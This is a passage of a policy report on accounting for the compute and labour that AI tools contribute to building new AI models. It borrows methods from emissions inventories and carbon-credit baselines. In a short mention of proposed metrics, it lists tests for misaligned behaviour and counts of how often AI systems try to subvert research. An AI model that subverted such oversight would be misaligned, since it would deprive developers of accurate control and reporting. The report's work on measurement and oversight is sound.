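# Measuring how much compute and labour AI tools contribute to building new AI models

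## What is being counted, and who needs the figures

Artificial intelligence (AI) research and development is all the work of making and improving AI models, from choosing ideas to training, testing and safety research. The companies that build the most capable models now do a growing part of that work with models they built earlier. In this report, an AI tool is any model or agent that a developer uses to make another model, called the successor model. Measuring the contribution of AI tools means tracking the computing power and working time that go into them, the tasks they perform, and how much they speed up the development of better models.

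Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code added to its codebase before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure above 90% for November. It is much less clear what these figures imply about how fast AI itself is improving.

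### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Work on a new one starts with ideas, such as a change to the model's design or a better way of scoring its answers, and researchers decide which to test. AI tools contribute least at this stage, but they do contribute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, mention an experiment in which models predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts. Anthropic went through its researchers' working sessions and picked 129 moments at which the researcher had gone off course. Its model Claude Mythos Preview saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session ended, judged the proposal better than the researcher's own next step 64% of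 the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% does not show how human and machine judgement compare in general.

AI tools have advanced furthest in engineering, the work of turning a chosen idea into code. They also help find faults. Anthropic describes a case in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the crashes to a single debugging setting in about two hours. The company estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days of work.

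A model learns from enormous amounts of text and, later, from practice tasks in simulated settings, which developers call environments. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that language models now filter training data at very large scale. One company employee told them he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand environments, far more than he could have built alone.

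Researchers try their ideas in small experiments before committing to a large training run. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise in this kind of work, which is to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the goal and the measure of success are fixed in advance, which is seldom true of research as a whole.

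Pre-training comes next. This is the long run in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text, and it needs months of planning and its own reserved hardware. AI tools can monitor these runs for signs of failure and help with repairs, although Chan and colleagues found little data on how well they do it. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often another model) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. AI tools are also used in evaluation, which tests the resulting model's ability and safety. Pistillo and colleagues list agents that generate test material and agents that summarise and analyse the findings.

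OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of AI use inside the company, reports that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. The steps in building a model also depend on one another, so a bug in the test infrastructure can delay a good idea for as long as a shortage of chips can.

### Compute and agents

All these steps consume compute, or processing power. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOPs. An accelerator-hour is one AI chip reserved or running for one hour, which is closer to what a developer pays for.

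Training compute is the compute used to train the successor model itself. Experiment compute goes into the smaller runs that developers use to decide how to set up the large one, including the many that produce nothing useful. Inference compute is what a model uses after training to answer questions and carry out tasks. Some of it serves customers. Internal inference serves the developer's own staff and agents, and it is the most direct evidence of AI tool use in a developer's compute records.

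An agent is a model that runs in a loop with access to tools. It writes a file, runs a command, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hours, and it may start other agents on parts of the job. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices the company charges outside developers, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. The research organisation as a whole ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent achieved anything. Pistillo and colleagues report a ratio of 5.7 for November.

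### Three quantities that do not convert into one another

Suppose agents write 80% of the code for a successor model, running them takes 5% of the developer's research compute, and the model comes out sooner by an unknown amount. The 5% is an input share, the part of the compute, hours or money spent that the developer credits to AI tools. The 80% is part of the work share, the part of research tasks that AI tools perform with a stated degree of independence. The unknown amount reflects acceleration, which is how many times faster models improve than in a stated earlier period, or than they would without AI tools.

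None of these figures can be used to calculate the others. Suppose the developer uses 100 units of compute, including 5 on agents and 40 on the final training run. If it doubles that run, the agents' share of compute drops from 5% to about 3.6%, even though they write the same code.

Estimating the time saved from the share of code that agents wrote also requires knowing how much of the schedule went on writing code, which neither percentage shows. If the project would have taken twelve months without agents, a quarter of them spent on code, then agents that did their 80% of the coding instantly would save a fifth of the schedule. The model would be ready after 9.6 months, or 1.25 times as fast. If code took up only 5% of the time, the saving would be about two weeks. If everyone was waiting for chips anyway, there may be no saving. These sums leave out the time people spend reviewing what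 the agents wrote. They also leave out the extra experiments that become possible when code is easier to produce, which may give the developer a better model instead of an earlier one.

An early arrival does not show what caused it. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026 and rose along with use of the company's coding agent, but the company's stock of compute also grew a great deal over the same period.

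Figures for Anthropic show how much these quantities can differ. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated an uplift of about four, meaning that they got about four times as much done with AI tools as without them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025, as Pistillo and colleagues report. The three figures have different dates and baselines, so they do not contradict each other, but nobody could have worked out the rate of model improvement from the increase in merged code.

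There is also no agreed way to convert gains in staff productivity into gains in overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress through staff productivity would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40-fold. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a guess that people working about five times faster would be enough. Because these estimates differ by a factor of eight, a measured productivity uplift is very weak evidence of how much overall progress has accelerated.

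### Who wants which figure

A company's risk team mostly wants to know how much AI accelerates research, because several developers' safety frameworks require stronger safeguards once the acceleration passes some threshold. The team usually has to rely on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covers automated research and concluded that its survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and to the coarseness and framing of the questions, and its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Risk teams can also use the share of each team's work done by AI to check whether human review is keeping up with AI output and whether safety research is falling behind.

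Regulators have some legal basis for requesting these figures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, and to report on it every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including in the development of other models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares the three regimes and finds that developers keep wide discretion over what to include. Regulators still have to decide what reporting to impose, whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement in research, and where to set thresholds. For these decisions they need input and work shares that are defined the same way at every company.

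Forecasters use the figures to revise their estimates of when very capable AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, proposes that planners should rethink any scenario that assumes a long wait if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. This trigger is a share of work, although the planners are worried about acceleration, and whether it has been met depends on what counts as "substantially". Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's own grading for August 2026, in which AI did large pieces of the work or more in over 90% of the company's research and development, and led it in 26%. If doing large pieces of the work counts, the company had passed the trigger by a wide margin; if only leading it counts, the company was about halfway there.

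### The published proposals

Toner and colleagues wrote *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. It grew out of a closed workshop in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. Participants held four different views of how the automation of AI research would unfold. In the first, AI tools take over more and more of the research, and the gains compound until progress becomes explosive. In the second, the same process begins but fizzles out because each round of research yields too little to power the next. In the third, the tasks AI cannot do limit the speed of progress. In the fourth, research keeps creating new kinds of work that need people, so progress may be very fast while humans remain central to it.

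The workshop found that new data may not show which of these views is right. Someone who expects slow progress can always say that the tasks automated so far were the easy ones, and someone who expects fast progress can treat any bottleneck as the next one to be overcome. This seriously limits forecasting. It matters less for accounting, because the question of whether agents used 5% of the compute last quarter has an answer whichever view is right.

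Toner and colleagues sort their indicators into broad AI capabilities, benchmarks for research tasks, and signs from inside companies. They mark some as especially feasible to collect and some as especially valuable. They give both marks to measurements of research progress and researchers' impressions, but neither to the distribution of research spending or patterns of employment, which are the indicators closest to an account of compute and labour.

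Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research institute GovAI, were more hopeful about such figures in March 2026. They propose 14 metrics in four families:

- Experimental metrics (five) test AI systems under controlled conditions. They cover performance on research tasks, comparisons with people and with mixed teams, tests of oversight, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score.
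- Survey metrics (two) ask staff how much AI helps them and what part it plays in high-stakes decisions.
- Operational metrics (three) follow research as it happens: how researchers spend their time, how many defects turn up in AI-generated work, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research.
- Organisational metrics (four) describe the company through its research headcount, its use of compute, the share of research spending that goes on compute, and the list of actions AI systems may take without approval.

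About half of the metrics in the set concern oversight and safety. Four metrics relate directly to compute and labour, and Chan and colleagues rate each for how feasible it is to collect and how sensitive it would be to share.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity | A weakness they name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | Moderate | Low to moderate | Misses mental effort and thinking away from the screen |
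| Research headcount and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | Headcount may stay high or even rise until automation is complete |
| Compute by type of use | Moderate to high | High | Companies may sort the same activity differently |
| Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate | Also rises with bigger training runs or dearer chips |

The breakdown of compute is probably the most useful of these measures for showing what AI tools contribute, since growth in internal inference relative to inference for customers would suggest automation rather than company growth. Companies also have the most reason to withhold it, because it exposes their resources to competitors. Many stopped disclosing even pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect the breakdown in confidence, perhaps publishing only totals for the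 industry. Staff surveys are easy to run and not very sensitive, but METR's review shows that they are weak evidence.

### Definitions, allocation rules and checks

These proposals specify what to measure, but mostly not how. They also define the activity differently. CSET's definition covers work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including designing and manufacturing better hardware. Chan and colleagues include safety and security research, but their pipeline excludes chip-making. They would leave business and product staff out of the headcount, while OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some managers and infrastructure builders. OpenAI published its figures partly to push the field toward shared standards. For now, it reports agent-workdays while Anthropic reports shares of code, and neither measure can be converted into the other.

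Rules for allocating a shared input between people and AI tools are missing. Chan and colleagues list experiments and internal inference as separate uses of compute, but an agent that designs and launches an experiment overnight uses both. If running agents takes 5% of a developer's compute and the experiments they launch take another 30%, the developer could truthfully report the agents' share as 5% or 35%. A model that grades answers during reinforcement learning raises the same problem, since its compute could count as training or internal inference. Toner and colleagues suggest comparing the compute used for "primarily" human-designed and AI-designed experiments. This would help, but they give no test for the common case in which a person poses the question and an agent works out the rest.

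The remaining gap is outside verification of companies' figures, which could be biased in either direction. Chan and colleagues worry that companies will understate automation for fear of government intervention, while the CSET authors think companies may release figures selectively to attract investment. Chan and colleagues propose that third parties corroborate the results or run the surveys themselves to a standard protocol, but they do not specify which records a reviewer should see or how much confidence the reviewer's approval should convey. Access is already a problem. In the most extensive outside assessment so far, METR's examination of Anthropic in autumn 2026, most of the decisive evidence was blacked out in the published version, and a planned check on the compute set aside for safety was dropped midway, according to Pistillo and colleagues.

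## What energy and emissions accounting can lend

Companies that report their greenhouse gas emissions have already had to deal with shared inputs, disputed boundaries and figures that outsiders struggle to check. Many follow the Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol's *A Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard*, published in 2001 and revised in 2004. The Protocol, formed in 1998, is a partnership of businesses, governments and non-governmental organisations.

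Energy and emissions accounting includes both inventories and savings estimates. An inventory adds up what a company emitted over a year. A savings estimate is how much more energy would have been used, or carbon emitted, without some measure, such as a new boiler or a protected forest. The share of a developer's compute that goes to AI tools is an inventory figure, while acceleration is a savings figure if it means progress compared with what would have happened without the tools. AI developers could largely copy the detailed rules that exist for inventories. Savings estimates have a much worse record, at least where the people claiming the savings also chose the baseline, which is the estimate of what would have happened otherwise.

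### How a company builds an inventory

A company first sets its boundary, the rule for which activities and organisations the account includes. It can count emissions in proportion to its ownership, or count all emissions from the operations it controls and none from others. Suppose a company owns two factories outright and has a 30% stake in a third that someone else runs, and each factory emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year. The company's emissions are 230 tonnes by ownership and 200 tonnes by control. Both figures are correct, as long as the company says which approach it used and applies it throughout.

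Next, the company lists its sources of emissions and collects activity data, such as litres of fuel burned or kilometres driven. Few companies measure the gas itself as it leaves the chimney. Most multiply each activity by an emission factor, a ratio of emissions to activity, and add up the results:

total emissions = sum over all sources of (activity × emission factor)

If the company burns 40,000 litres of heating oil and the factor is 2.5 kilograms of CO2 per litre (a round number for the example), the oil accounts for 100 tonnes. Using 500 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity at 0.2 tonnes per MWh adds another 100 tonnes, for a total of 200. The company converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 with an equal warming effect and adds them to the same total.

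The GHG Protocol advises against leaving out emission sources below a set size, because a company has to estimate a source to know that it is small, and by then it has done most of the work of including it. The aerospace manufacturer United Technologies once thought that the jet fuel it burned in engine tests might be small enough to ignore, but the fuel turned out to make up 9–13% of the company's annual energy use. AI developers could make the same mistake with models that filter data or grade answers in the background, since no member of staff uses them directly.

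A careful inventory also includes an estimate of its uncertainty. Meters have a known precision, but for most inputs the company has a single reading and has to ask an expert how wrong it might be. The resulting ranges are very uncertain and seldom allow comparisons between companies. Changes over time are more reliable. If a meter reads 5% high every year, the total is 5% too high but the year-to-year percentage change is right. If the percentage error varies, the measured change is wrong too. For example, a developer whose logging of agents improved every quarter would report rising agent use even if actual use stayed flat.

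### One tonne in several accounts

The GHG Protocol sorts a company's emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and lorries. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that the company buys and uses. Scope 3 covers all other emissions that result from the company's activities, including those from its suppliers' factories and its customers' use of its products.

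The same tonne can therefore appear in several companies' accounts. In an example from the standard, a power station generates 100 MWh and emits 20 tonnes. A trader buys the electricity and resells it to a utility, which loses 5 MWh in its wires and delivers the other 95 MWh to a customer. Their reports look like this, in tonnes:

| Company | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Scope 3 | Optional extra information |
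|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 20 | – | – | – |
| Trader | – | – | – | 20 |
| Utility | – | 1 | 19 | – |
| Customer | – | 19 | 1 | – |

Each column adds up to the 20 tonnes that reached the atmosphere, but the whole table adds up to 80, even though none of the companies has made a mistake. A total for all four has to use only one column, and the companies have to use the same approach to ownership and control.

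Compute can similarly be counted more than once. A cloud provider, the developer that rents its chips and a contractor that uses the developer's model to make training data could each truthfully report the same accelerator-hour. Industry totals like those Chan and colleagues suggest would need a rule about who counts that hour.

Scope 3 emissions can be much larger than the other two scopes combined. DHL Express Nordic, a transport company, reported 7,317 tonnes under Scopes 1 and 2 and 327,634 tonnes under Scope 3, because it paid other firms to do most of the driving. Yet the 2004 standard makes reporting Scope 3 optional. A separate standard from 2011 requires companies to report 15 categories of it, according to *Summary of Alignments and Differences Between GHG Protocol and Climate Disclosure Mandates* (2025). The GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* argues that the current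 rules still do not produce comparable totals, even for companies in the same industry. Similarly, an AI developer could hand its data work to a contractor that relies heavily on models, and then report a lower share of AI use than a rival that does the same work itself.

### Comparing one year with another

To follow its emissions over time, a company picks a base year for which it has reliable data and compares later years with it. The comparison gets harder when the company buys or sells operations. The GHG Protocol gives the example of a company that emits 50 tonnes in its base year and 60 tonnes the year after, because production has grown. It then buys a factory that emitted 15 tonnes in the base year and now emits 20, which brings the company's total to 80 tonnes, 60% above the original 50. But the factory was already emitting under its previous owner, so the company adds the factory's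 15 tonnes to its base-year figure. That raises the figure to 65 tonnes, and the increase comes to 23%.

Companies also have to recalculate the base year when they find a significant error or a new method significantly changes the result. They do not recalculate when their own operations grow or shrink, because the account exists to show those changes. They also add nothing to the base year for a newly bought factory that did not exist then.

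Each company decides for itself what counts as significant, although some reporting schemes set a number. The California Climate Action Registry used 10% of base-year emissions. In May 2025, most members of a working group at the GHG Protocol (2025) wanted to require every company to set a threshold, but they were split on whether the threshold had to be a number. Base-year rules were still under discussion in August 2026, according to GHG Protocol's *CS Full TWG Meeting 8* (2026).

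AI developers could adopt these rules almost unchanged. If a developer starts counting its grading models as internal inference, the AI share of its compute will rise without any change in how it does research, so it should restate the earlier figures using the new definition. If its staff start using agents more, it should keep the earlier figures as they are.

### Two totals for the same electricity

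Some accounting choices have no single right answer. Suppose a factory uses 1,000 MWh from a grid that emits an average of 0.2 tonnes per MWh, and has a contract to buy the same amount of electricity from a wind farm. The location-based method applies the average for the power stations that supply the area, which gives 200 tonnes. The market-based method counts the electricity the company chose to buy, which gives zero. Since 2015, companies with such contracts have had to report both figures, as GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) explains.

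The same solution would work for agents that launch experiments. If a developer could truthfully put its agents' share of compute at either 5% or 35%, it could report both figures under separate names.

Companies report two figures, but people still disagree about what the market-based one is for. The GHG Protocol proposed that large companies match their clean electricity purchases to their consumption hour by hour, and buy from plants that could plausibly deliver the electricity to them. It received nearly 1,100 responses by the end of January 2026, and support for hourly matching was low. Many respondents argued that the figure describes purchases and so needs no physical link to the electricity a company uses. Others wanted companies' claims to correspond to real growth in clean power, and some of them would allow only claims linked to newer projects. In July the board that oversees the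 standard asked for further work on several versions of the method.

The respondents who wanted to count only newer projects were looking for evidence of what a purchase had caused. An inventory cannot provide this, because it records only what happened.

### Savings against a baseline

Energy engineers regularly have to estimate what a measure caused, for instance to find out whether new equipment has paid for itself. The Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO) publishes a widely known protocol for this. The formula in EVO's *IPMVP Generally Accepted M&V Principles* (2018) amounts to:

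savings = baseline use ± adjustments − actual use

Baseline use is what the site consumed before the change, and actual use is what it consumed afterwards. The adjustments account for everything else that changed in the meantime. Routine adjustments cover things that vary all the time, such as weather and output, while non-routine adjustments cover rarer changes, such as an extra shift or a larger building.

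Suppose a factory used 1,000 MWh in a year when it made 100,000 parts. It estimates from its records that it needs 400 MWh however many parts it makes, plus 6 MWh for every thousand parts. It installs new motors and uses 900 MWh the following year, a drop of 100 MWh. How much the motors saved, if anything, depends on that year's output. If output rose to 125,000 parts, the old motors would have needed 400 + (6 × 125) = 1,150 MWh, so the new ones saved 250 MWh. If output fell to 75,000 parts, the old motors would have needed only 850 MWh, so the new ones used 50 MWh more.

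Savings are energy that nobody used, so no meter can record them and any figure for them is an estimate. Small errors in the baseline become large errors in that estimate. If the old motors would really have needed 1,100 MWh in the high-output year, the factory's baseline was less than 5% too high, but its savings estimate was 25% too high.

EVO tells engineers to use a baseline that covers a full operating cycle and comes from just before the decision to make the change. Where they must use judgement, they should avoid overstating savings. They should also consider effects outside the part of the site they are measuring. Efficient lamps give off less heat, for example, so the heating may have to work harder. Agents that speed up coding can similarly leave people with more code to review.

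Acceleration works the same way, except that it divides the actual rate of progress by the estimated rate instead of subtracting. The adjustments would have to allow for extra chips and staff, among other things. OpenAI's record number of experiments per active experimenter has no such adjustment.

### How often baselines were inflated

Sellers of carbon credits are paid according to a baseline. The developer of a project, such as a scheme to protect a forest, sets the baseline by estimating what emissions would have been without the project, then subtracts the actual emissions and sells the difference as credits. Buyers often use these credits to offset their own emissions.

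In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had earned credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions. They estimate that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions. The share was 68% for projects that destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from refrigerant production, 25% for avoided deforestation and 11% for efficient cookstoves. The studies found no statistically significant reductions from wind farms in China or changes in forest management in the United States.

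The baselines went wrong in several ways. In the United States, forest owners often compared their land with a regional average. Those who joined the scheme had already been logging less than average for decades, so they could earn credits without changing anything. Some chemical plants in Russia began producing much more waste gas once they could earn credits by destroying it. In a randomised trial in India, households that received an efficient stove used no less firewood than households that didn't. Forty percent of the households that received one kept using their old stove too, and some may have cooked bigger meals.

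All three problems could affect figures about AI. A developer could measure acceleration only in the teams already moving fastest. If managers rewarded agent-workdays, staff could leave agents running for no purpose. Agents may also do work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as extra experiments, without replacing any human work.

The best evidence on how the exaggeration arises comes from forest carbon credits. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combines six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Most of the projects (36) had slowed deforestation, but together they claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported. The nine projects that issued the most credits accounted for much of the excess, and without them the ratio was about four.

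Project developers based their forecasts on reference areas they chose themselves, which tended to be easier to reach and less densely forested than the protected land. One project in Peru was 95% forest and, on average, more than 25 hours' travel from healthcare, a proxy for remoteness. Its reference area was 78% forest and about 14 hours away. Among the 17 projects with enough data, the choice of reference area explained roughly 57% of the exaggeration and the forecasts about 78%. These add up to more than 100% because differences between satellite maps partly offset them. Developers could also choose between several approved forecasting methods, and both they and the certifiers had a financial interest in issuing more credits.

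The independent estimates also rely on baselines that can be wrong. Probst and colleagues report that two research teams assessed the same 26 forest projects and both found that most of the credits were not real. But one team put the real share at 10.5% and the other at 18.5%, and their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated. *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* applied nine statistical methods to 36 projects and found effects close to zero for most of them. The projects' ranking was very similar with each method. Some people in the industry said the researchers' satellite maps missed deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues checked this in the project areas and found that the map they used detected more deforestation than the developers' own maps. It is therefore fairly certain that credits were badly inflated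 overall, but the amount of inflation in any one project is much less certain.

This record is a stronger warning for estimates of acceleration, where a company would choose its own baseline, than for energy savings in a single factory. Engineers there can study the same machines before and after the change, so the record does not show that those savings are inflated to the same degree. AI companies may have reasons to understate acceleration as well as to exaggerate it.

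### Matching the parts to AI development

The table below matches each part of these accounts to its nearest equivalent in AI development. The pairings are this report's own, but some of the AI quantities come from published work, which is named in the last column. Human-equivalent hours are the time a skilled person would have needed to do the useful work that an agent delivered.

| Energy or emissions accounting | Nearest equivalent in AI development | How well it fits | Origin of the AI side |
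|---|---|---|---|
| Company boundary | Which teams, subsidiaries and contractors count | Well | Published in part: Chan and colleagues and Toner and colleagues define the activity differently |
| Activity data | Accelerator-hours, staff hours and agent-workdays | Well for compute, less well for labour | Published: Chan and colleagues (compute and staff time), OpenAI (agent-workdays) |
| Emission factor | Human-equivalent hours per agent-workday | Badly | Constructed here |
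| Scope 1 | Compute and labour under the developer's control | Fairly well | Constructed here |
| Scope 2 | Use of models bought from other developers | Fairly well | Constructed here |
| Scope 3 | Use of AI by data suppliers and other contractors | Fairly well, but records are hard to get | Constructed here |
| Base-year recalculation | Restating old figures after a takeover or a new definition | Well | Constructed here |
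| Location-based and market-based totals | Agents' compute with and without the experiments they launch | Well | Constructed here |
| Adjusted baseline | Rate of progress without AI tools but with the same chips and staff | Badly | Constructed here |
| Effects outside the measured area | Extra review work and extra experiments | Fairly well | Constructed here |

Input shares correspond to the inventory rows, and acceleration corresponds to the baseline row. The work share has no real equivalent, because emissions accountants don't need to measure how independently equipment works.

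### Where the analogy breaks down

A tonne of CO2 has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from a power station or a lorry, so it makes sense to add the two together. Accelerator-hours can be added nearly as well, although an hour on a new chip does more than an hour on an old one. Hours of research can also be added, but the total is a poor measure of what they achieved. An hour spent deciding which experiment to run can matter more than the week spent running it, and there is no common unit for the difference.

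Another problem is that agent work has no stable conversion factor. A litre of heating oil will release as much CO2 next year as it does now, because chemistry determines the amount. But the useful work an agent does in an hour depends on the task, the model and the instructions. A factor that a developer measured in spring could be badly out of date by autumn, after one or two new models. It could also be wrong from the start for work outside the tasks used to measure it.

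Research tasks also depend on one another in a way that sources of emissions do not. If a company's boiler emits 20 tonnes and its lorries emit 30, removing the boiler saves 20 tonnes and removing the lorries saves 30, which add up to the total of 50. Suppose a researcher working alone gets two useful results a month, an agent working alone gets none, and together they get ten. Removing the agent reduces the output by eight, and removing the researcher reduces it by ten, so their contributions add up to 18 although they produced only ten results. Emissions accountants face a milder version of this problem when one plant produces both heat and electricity, and they divide the emissions by an agreed convention. A developer can do the same for agents and people, but the percentages will partly reflect the convention.

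The baseline is the weakest point. Swinfield and colleagues could compare protected forests with similar forests that nobody had enrolled in a scheme. There are only a few frontier AI developers, and they all use AI tools, so there is no similar company without them for comparison. A developer could compare itself with its own past, but its chips, staff and methods have also changed, and AI tools arrived gradually, with no clear date separating before from after. An outside reviewer could check a developer's compute logs much as verifiers check emissions records for carbon trading, but couldn't tell from them how fast the developer would have progressed without AI tools.

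## Setting the boundary of the account

A reviewer can check a developer's compute logs only if the developer has said which logs belong in the account. The developer has to specify the model or dates, the teams, the activities and the suppliers that the account covers. Each of these choices can greatly change the reported AI share, even if the work itself stays the same.

### One model or one period

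An account can cover everything that went into one successor model, or everything the developer did between two dates. People worried about a particular model would prefer the first kind. But work is hard to assign to a single model, because models share research, some are never released, and work on the next one starts before the last one is finished. An account of a fixed period avoids this problem, because every accelerator-hour and working day has a date. It also suits regulators who want regular reports.

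Suppose a developer uses 200 units of research compute in a year. The final training run for model A takes 50 units, the run for model B takes 30, and a third model that the developer abandons takes 20. The other 100 units go on research that A and B share, including 16 units for running agents. In the calendar account, agents used 8% of the compute. In the accounts for the two models, their share depends on how the developer divides the shared research:

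| Treatment of shared research | Agents' share, model A | Agents' share, model B |
|---|---|---|
| All to A, which came out first | 10.7% | 0% |
| Half to each | 8% | 10% |
| In proportion to the final training runs | 8.9% | 8.9% |

The proportional split is probably the safest of the three, since the developer can't change the result by releasing one model before the other. Still, a model with a bigger training run did not necessarily gain more from the research.

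In a calendar account, the agents' share can change even when their work stays the same. A final training run can dominate one quarter and be absent from the next, so the agents' share falls and then recovers. A running total for the last four quarters smooths out some of this. It is most practical to keep the records by date and label each job with its project, so that the developer can put together an account for any model later.

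### Failed runs

The 20 units for the abandoned model appear in neither model's account. One reason to leave them out is that nothing from that run ended up in a finished model, but the developer still paid for it, and a failure can show researchers which ideas to drop. Leaving out failed experiments could also remove a large part of the total. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went on experiments.

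Leaving out failures also distorts the comparison between people and agents. Suppose agents launch 60 experiments and people launch 40, all of the same size. Ten of the agents' experiments and 20 of the people's lead to a change in the model. Agents account for 60% of all experiments but only 33% of the successful ones. The agents' input share is 60%. A developer that publishes the 33% figure should give it a separate name, because it measures results.

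Failed experiments therefore belong in the account, counted the same way as successful ones. Abandoned models belong in the calendar account, and the accounts for individual models can list them on a separate line.

### Which teams

A boundary around the research teams, like the one Chan and colleagues draw for headcount, excludes people whose work has little to do with making models. A wider boundary also includes the engineers who maintain the chips and shared software, without whom the researchers could do very little. Counting people by what they do is better than counting them by department, because a reorganisation could change the department figures even if nobody's work had changed.

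The developer can choose the boundary but has to apply it to both people and agents. Suppose 300 researchers and 100 infrastructure engineers each work one day, and agents put in 600 agent-workdays for each group. The ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays is 2 for the researchers alone and 3 for both groups together. If the developer counts all the agents but only the researchers, it gets 4, which is too high in both cases.

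The account should include safety researchers but report them separately, because a single average would hide whether safety research is falling behind. Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions of research and development could make spending easier to compare across companies. Tax rules differ between countries, so this would work best for companies that report under the same rules.

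### Which activities

Economists often study automation by breaking jobs into tasks. In the United States they use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match for a researcher at a frontier AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first of the 15 tasks listed for that job is analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which would cover almost everything an AI engineer does.

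Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, provides a more detailed list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list has more than 60 tasks in six categories, which follow the research cycle: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. For example, "run" covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service for customers stable.

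The authors drew up the list from a literature review and brainstorming. They split up any task with parts that AI might automate at very different times. They went into more detail on tasks that call for research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will manage these. They considered sorting the tasks by stage of training but decided against it, since tasks such as writing code for experiments would appear at several stages and others would fit none. Finally, they graded each task by how far they thought current AI automates it.

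A developer can use the six categories as a checklist, but it still has to decide doubtful cases. For each category, the table gives an example of the work and a doubtful case.

| Category | Example | A doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Choosing the next experiment | A product manager's request that changes the research plan |
| Design | Planning how to test an idea | Advice from an outside academic |
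| Build | Writing code for experiments | Software that research and product teams both use |
| Run | Monitoring a training run | Keeping the service for customers stable |
| Analyse | Looking for patterns across runs | Studying customers' complaints about the current model |
| Communicate | Writing a memo on the main findings | Writing the public announcement of a model |

The most important boundary decision is whether to count the service for customers, because it can use an enormous amount of compute. Epoch AI lists the engineering work of keeping that service stable as a research task, while Chan and colleagues treat external deployment as a separate use of compute. If a developer counted the compute that serves customers as research, the agents' share could look tiny. It makes more sense to exclude both that compute and the labour of maintaining the service, and to state the exclusion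 in the account.

Leaving out whole categories has the opposite effect. Suppose building is a quarter of the work, and agents do 80% of it but only 20% of the rest. The work share would be 80% if the account covered only building, but 35% if it covered all six categories.

Epoch AI calls the list of tasks a first attempt. The list does not record how staff spend their days, and it doesn't come from a survey of researchers like Epoch AI's earlier *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), whose participants expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The tasks may overlap, in which case a developer could count the same hour twice. They also differ greatly in size, so the fraction of tasks that AI has automated is not the fraction of work it has automated.

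The list also describes research as people do it now. Agents that can pass results directly to one another might never need to write a memo, and future systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. A developer should therefore keep an "other" category and track its share of the agents' compute. If that share keeps growing, the list is out of date.

### Tools, data and models from outside

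The list covers work inside a frontier company, so a developer needs separate rules for what it buys or downloads. These inputs correspond roughly to Scopes 2 and 3 in emissions accounting.

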